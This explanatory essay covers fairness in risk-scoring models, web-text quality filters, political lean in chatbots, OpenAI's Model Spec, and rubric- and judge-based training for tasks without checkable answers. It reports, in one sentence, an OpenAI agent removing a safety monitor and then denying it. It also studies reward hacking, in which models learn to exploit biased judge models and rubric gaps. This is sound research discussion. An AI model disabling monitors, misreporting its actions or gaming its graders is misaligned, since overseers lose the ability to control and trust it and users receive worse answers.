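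Better engineering can't fully remove the unequal errors. Suppose that "high risk" means a 60% chance of another arrest and "low risk" means 20%, in both groups. In group A, the model rates 50 of 100 people as high risk. Sixty of the 100 are never arrested again, and 20 of those 60 (33%) had been rated high risk. In group B, the model rates 20 of 100 people as high risk. Seventy-two of the 100 are never arrested again, and 8 of those 72 (11%) had been rated high risk. The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but among people who are never arrested again, those in group A are three times as likely to have been rated high risk. Whenever groups have different arrest rates, the makers of an imperfect model have to choose whether to give up equal error rates or ratings that mean the same thing in each group.

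Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate unless the developers can answer all seven objections. They found some evidence for every objection in each of the eight systems. But much of that evidence was partial, including all of it for a life insurance model, and they chose the eight systems because their consequences were serious. Their study makes a good case for asking developers to justify their systems, but it can't show that most such systems would fail.

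The standard reply is that people who make such decisions are also biased, and are harder to audit. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the health-care study, made this argument in the New York Times in 2019. He and the economist Marianne Bertrand had sent out nearly 5,000 invented CVs to show that employers discriminated by race, and those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks. Finding the bias in the health-care model took only an analysis of existing records, and the manufacturer could reduce it by changing a label, but nobody can retrain thousands of hiring managers that way.

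Obermeyer and colleagues had the health-care model's inputs, outputs and label, but they say that outside researchers rarely get these because most such software is proprietary. A model is therefore easier to audit than a person only if its owner gives auditors access. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight systems they examined gave people a satisfactory way to challenge a decision.

Formulas have had a better record than experts from Meehl onwards, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple formulas that a person can work out by hand did about as well as machine learning. The record therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of complex models. An authority could publish a simple formula and get much of the consistency without the secrecy. Where nobody can predict success well, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.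 Simple rules also have faults, because officials seldom test whether they work and organised groups lobby for favourable treatment.

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm, so the dispute often depends on how the model and the current decision-makers compare on the same cases. Selective labels make that comparison hard in bail and lending.

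### Which text counts as good?

The makers of language models use proxies from the start, because they can't read billions of web pages to find the good ones. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page with probability

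(2 − s)^−9

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of getting into the training data, a page with 0.8 had 19%, and a page with 0.5 had under 3%. Small differences in style could therefore greatly affect which pages the model was trained on.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter for their 2022 paper *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas. The scores didn't match other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The filter measured how closely a page resembled the chosen examples, and the people who write for Wikipedia or vote on Reddit aren't representative of the public.

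School newspapers may also differ in the subjects they cover, so the result doesn't show that the filter penalised dialect or grammar alone. A preference in the filter also doesn't show that the finished model is biased. Still, rural students' writing could count for less without OpenAI holding any view about rural schools.

### Whose opinions does a chatbot express?

A model's makers also instruct the people who rate its answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people could therefore prefer different answers to the same dangerous request at each stage.

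To find out whose views a model expresses, researchers often give it questions from opinion polls. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their measure was

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

where the distance is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's pattern into the group's. Models trained on human feedback had shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people.

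Such a score can hide whether a model takes a side. Suppose a question has three options, and half of a group picks the first and half the last. If a model always picks the first, half its answers would have to move two steps to match the group, an average distance of 1, so its similarity is 0.5. If a model always picks the middle option, every answer would have to move one step, so its similarity is also 0.5.

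In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether polls like these reveal stable cultural values in models. Models' answers changed a good deal with the format of the question. A model's similarity to a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its similarity on others, and instructions to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. Minor choices of method could lead a researcher to quite different conclusions about the same model.

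IssueBench, a 2025 paper by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests models with writing requests rather than multiple-choice questions. It combines 212 political issues with about 3,900 kinds of request taken from real conversations, such as requests for a blog post, so one odd wording has little effect on the results. Each model tended to take the same side of an issue repeatedly, and different companies' models had similar leanings. On the issues where the researchers could compare them with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

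Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, often including Democrats, saw most models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who has the facts wrong, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong.

The three methods measure different things, so their results can differ. IssueBench is the best guide to what users are likely to read. Its results and the ratings together make it fairly well established that the models of that time leaned left of centre on American politics. None of this work identifies which choice caused the lean. It could come from the text, the filter, the raters or their instructions, and companies publish too little about these for outsiders to tell.

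### Values on paper

Companies have also begun to state openly what their models should value. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since October 29, 2026, it has centred on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

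Instructions still usually come first. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Most of the other rules are defaults that people can change. For example, the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to argue for one side. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it shouldn't treat a guess about what the person wants to hear as such a request.

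The makers' values matter most when an instruction may not reflect what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Another company could reasonably have given more weight to preventing the regret.

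Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict and argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. If so, much of the weighing happens in training, where the public can't see it. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI, in retiring rules about style, has played down earlier guidance to love humanity and be curious. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude puts more emphasis on character.

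Writing down a value doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had reported only a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

A published value at least gives people something to check the model against. If an OpenAI model favours one party when nobody has asked it to take a side, it falls short of the company's own standard, and OpenAI can't easily defend the lean as a policy. Similarly, the health-care manufacturer had chosen to predict costs, not to put Black patients at a disadvantage, so once it saw the evidence it had no reason to defend the result and helped to correct it.

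Evidence alone can't settle an objection to a value that somebody chose on purpose. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. If a reader thinks this goal has no place in a chatbot's guidance, no measurement would prove OpenAI wrong. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new version's balance, according to Constantin, but the company still decides which objections to act on.

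## Can systems be trained where no answer can be checked?

OpenAI can state that a model should care about people, but it can't write a program that checks whether an answer shows care. Legal advice and research reports present the same problem. In spring 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how far training in those areas would improve performance elsewhere.

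Toner also pointed out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical is a factual question, but answering it requires a laboratory. A program can quickly check whether a poem meets fixed constraints, even though no single poem is the right one.

For everything that a program can't check, developers need another source of scores.

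### Predicting which answer people prefer

The most familiar substitute for a checkable answer is a reward model's prediction of which answer people would prefer. Training on these predictions can produce large gains. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model's predictions are most reliable for answers like the ones annotators compared, and training moves the chatbot's answers away from those. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second to imitate it. Training against the second model beyond a certain point lowered the score from the first, as *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts. Reward models also tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length and formatting,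 and they need a great many comparisons.

### Scoring with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the predicted preference with a separate list of criteria for each question. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes the criteria, 7.5 of them on average. It marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training writes 16 answers, and a judge model decides which criteria each answer meets. The score is

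score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

and the rest of the training works as it does with an automatic check. In fact, a rubric with the single criterion "matches the correct answer" is an automatic check, since the score can only be 1 or 0.

Suppose someone asks whether they can eat cooked rice that stood on the kitchen counter all night. Answer A is short: throw it away, because reheating won't make it safe. Answer B explains at length how bacteria multiply in warm rice, mentions that their toxin can survive reheating and gives good advice on storage. It then adds that the rice is probably fine if it smells normal. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for essential (1.0) and important (0.7) criteria, the scores might be:

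| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to throw the rice away | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains that bacteria grow in rice at room temperature | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Warns that reheating doesn't make the rice safe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Explains how to store cooked rice | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.7 (50%) | 2.4 (71%) |

Answer B wins although it could make the reader ill. The judge applied the criteria correctly, because B meets three of the four and none of them concerns bad advice about smell. A fifth criterion, "doesn't suggest that a normal smell means the rice is safe", would reverse the result, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. With the pitfall weight of 0.9 for this criterion, A would score 2.6 out of 4.3 (60%) and B 2.4 (56%).

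Gunjal and colleagues measured the gain by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical conversations from a test called HealthBench and testing it on 1,000 others. Doctors had written grading criteria for every conversation.

| Source of the training score | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
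| Rubric from a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from doctors | 34.8% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating, which worked somewhat better than adding up the criteria's weights. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by doctors, which matters for cost. One generic rubric for every question did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

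However, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, whether or not they are better. Multiple-choice science questions avoid this problem because they are graded against an answer key. A related model scored up to 7% higher on them, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's plain rating. Some of the improvement was therefore real, though probably less than the medical scores suggest.

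### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't reward a fact its author didn't know, or penalise a trick that the model discovers only during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) let the rubric change as the model learned. Their model, also called DR Tulu, has 8 billion weights and is one of the deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested on incomplete questions.

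Before training, a language model acting as the rubric writer searches for material on each question and uses it to write initial criteria. At every training step, DR Tulu writes several reports on the same question. The rubric writer reads the reports and their search results, then adds new criteria. Some reward useful information that only some of the reports contain. Others penalise bad practices, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. A judge model grades the reports, and the program deletes any criterion on which they all score the same, since it can't affect the advantages. To limit computation, the program keeps only the criteria on which the reports' scores differ most.

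The rubric writer can check a report because it sees every set of searches, while each report draws on only one. It can therefore notice what a report missed, even if it couldn't have written a better one itself.

Across four tests of long answers, the starting model averaged 31.9 with search tools. Imitating examples of GPT-5's work raised this to 53.9, and reinforcement learning with rubrics raised it to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's own research agent at 64.9. Imitation therefore contributed more than the rubrics did. The changing rubrics added at most 2 points over the initial ones, although the gap was still widening as training went on. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* also reports that changing rubrics beat fixed ones written by people.

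The method doesn't depend on a strong model to write the rubrics and judge the answers. Shao and colleagues repeated part of the training with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, doing both tasks. After 1,000 steps the gain was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the stronger GPT models did them.

### Reference answers without a judge

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, a training method that needs no judge, only a question and one good answer. In one example, the task is to find the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1, and the reference answer is 33. The model writes out its reasoning. The program then calculates the probability the model assigns to "33" after that reasoning, and reinforces reasoning that raises that probability. It also trains the model to produce the reference answer directly, as in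 ordinary fine-tuning.

Because the program never compares two answers, the reference can be a whole page of proof. Ideally, training would raise the probability p of the reference answer averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. That is hard to do directly, so JEPO raises a quantity that can't exceed it (the J stands for Jensen's inequality):

average of log p ≤ log of average p

If one attempt gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the average of the logarithms is −0.92 and the logarithm of the average is −0.69. Averaging the probabilities from several attempts before taking the logarithm narrows this gap, and that version of JEPO worked better.

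On a standard set of mathematics problems, JEPO did about as well on new questions as training with an automatic checker. Tang and colleagues then used a harder set in which the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers, many of them long expressions that could be correctly written in several ways. JEPO scored slightly higher on this set after a judge model gave credit for correct answers that the checker had missed. JEPO also made reference proofs more probable than ordinary fine-tuning did.

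The result for proofs is the closest to open-ended work and also the weakest. Nobody graded the proofs the model wrote, and a valid proof that differs from the reference may get little credit. One reference answer would be a poor guide for a business plan or a eulogy, because good versions of these have even less in common.

### Learning to please the judge

Judge models, like automatic checkers, make both random and systematic errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as

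judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

where bias includes a liking for long answers or for answers that praise themselves. The bias is the part that a model can learn to exploit.

Researchers usually detect this by having a stronger judge grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the comparison works even if one judge is stricter. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount shifts a judge's whole curve up, but it can't make that judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall.

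In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table also shows how well each training judge agreed with human experts on a separate set of answers, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for failures.

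| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with experts | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 76.3 | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 74.5 | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 80.2 | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 80.1 | 19–28% throughout |

The two judges differ by only four to six points in agreement with experts, yet GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria during training. A judge's record on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Egashira and colleagues found the same for automatic checkers. The medical model trained with the weaker judge improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain while its training score kept rising. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, exploited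 the weaker judge to a similar degree.

The judges' most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. They also gave credit for things an answer only implied, or just for being on the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with experts, which is about how well human graders agree with one another on similar tests. The panel members did no better than GPT-OSS-120B.

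A better judge also doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It also made the answers nearly three times as long.

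This is the rice problem on a larger scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for faults it should avoid. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the criteria about faults made no difference to their results. They suggested that models write such criteria badly because it takes experience to foresee what will go wrong.

The reversal was large partly because of the panel's instructions. When the panel had no rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues told it to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice but nearly the opposite of what the rubrics rewarded. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

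In one of their side experiments, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the panel when the rubric was in the prompt. The model trained with the weaker judge always scored more than 0.45 points lower without the rubric in the prompt than with it. The model could evidently already produce most of what the rubric asked for, which suggests that the training was mainly teaching it what to include in an answer.

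One remedy, Rubric Dropout, hides a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training by measuring the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when the rubric is absent. This measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, so a developer could use it instead of a panel.

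### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If practice on mathematics and code made models better at everything else, developers would have less need for judges. In 2025, Toner saw some signs of this. Models trained to reason about mathematics had learned to notice their mistakes and break problems into parts, which should help with almost any work. Toner guessed that automatic grading would work for only a small share of useful tasks, but models would then need only small, hand-picked sets of examples to do well on many others.

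The few experiments that compare tasks with checkable and uncheckable answers have mixed results. In Tang and colleagues' harder set of problems, a model that could learn only from checkable answers also improved on the uncheckable problems, though one trained with JEPO improved more. But both kinds were mathematics problems, which probably need similar skills. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on long reports alone raised DR Tulu's average score on short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%.

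Going from short questions to long reports was harder. When Shao and colleagues left long reports out of the examples that DR Tulu imitated, its scores on long tasks dropped substantially. Two older agents trained by other researchers on short questions averaged 14.9 and 10.3 on the long tests, although one of those tests weights citations heavily and these agents didn't provide any. Another agent with mostly short-answer training reached 50.0, so such training doesn't rule out good reports. Mixing the two may work best. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

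These models are all small by current standards. The boldest claim about leading models comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access and little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

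That is impressive, but the work was at least partly checkable, because everyone could see whether the crashes stopped, even though nobody told Claude how to find the fault. A Claude model also decided which sessions counted as successes, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason to want an independent check of those decisions.

The claim of "the same curve" is also hard to test when the measures have different units. Claude's speed-up of a training program, a fully checkable task, rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an investigation calls for judgement, and there a judge preferred Claude's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to go off course, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.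 Both measures improved, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether they improved at the same rate. Favaro and Clark themselves report that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is more doubtful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on July 2, 2026, Ord argued that companies optimise models to give answers that users find convincing. Models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. Suppose a report makes 20 specific claims, four of them wrong, and a newer model's report makes ten, two of them wrong. A reader finds half as many errors, but the share of correct claims is still 80% and the report contains less information. (Mahmoud and colleagues' model went the other way and made more claims, including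 more false ones, so pleasing a grader doesn't always lead to vagueness.)

Ord also thinks that some skills depend on experience that more computing can't speed up. He compares an AI that became extraordinarily intelligent in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. He thinks such an AI might need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. If that is right, gains should level off sooner in work where the results of a decision take years to appear. This is a prediction, and Ord offers no measurements of such a slowdown.

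In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found indirect evidence for weak transfer in what AI companies buy. He noted that they pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools but not for most work. He gave the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress, partly because of AI's results in mathematics. But mathematical work can be checked, so those results don't count against his argument about transfer.

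Results on real jobs don't settle the dispute either. Scale AI contrasted rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress elsewhere, citing a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The best score is now 41.3%, and people grade the work without any automatic check. The rise favours Anthropic's view that the squishier abilities are improving quickly. But companies rarely disclose what they train on, so it could come from transfer from other tasks or from direct practice on similar projects, graded with rubrics and judges.

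An inexpensive first test would be for outside experts to regrade a sample of Anthropic's open-ended sessions, old and new, without knowing which model had done the work. If they also found a rise of about 50 points, the Claude judge could be ruled out as the cause. To test transfer, a developer could train one model in stages on checkable tasks alone and have experts grade its legal advice or research plans after each stage. If Anthropic is right, the experts' grades should keep rising along with the mathematics scores. Ord's doubts would gain support if the experts' grades flattened while mathematics kept improving, or if only judge models gave rising grades. The experts would need to count specific claims as well as errors, so that they didn't mistake a vaguer answer for a more accurate one.
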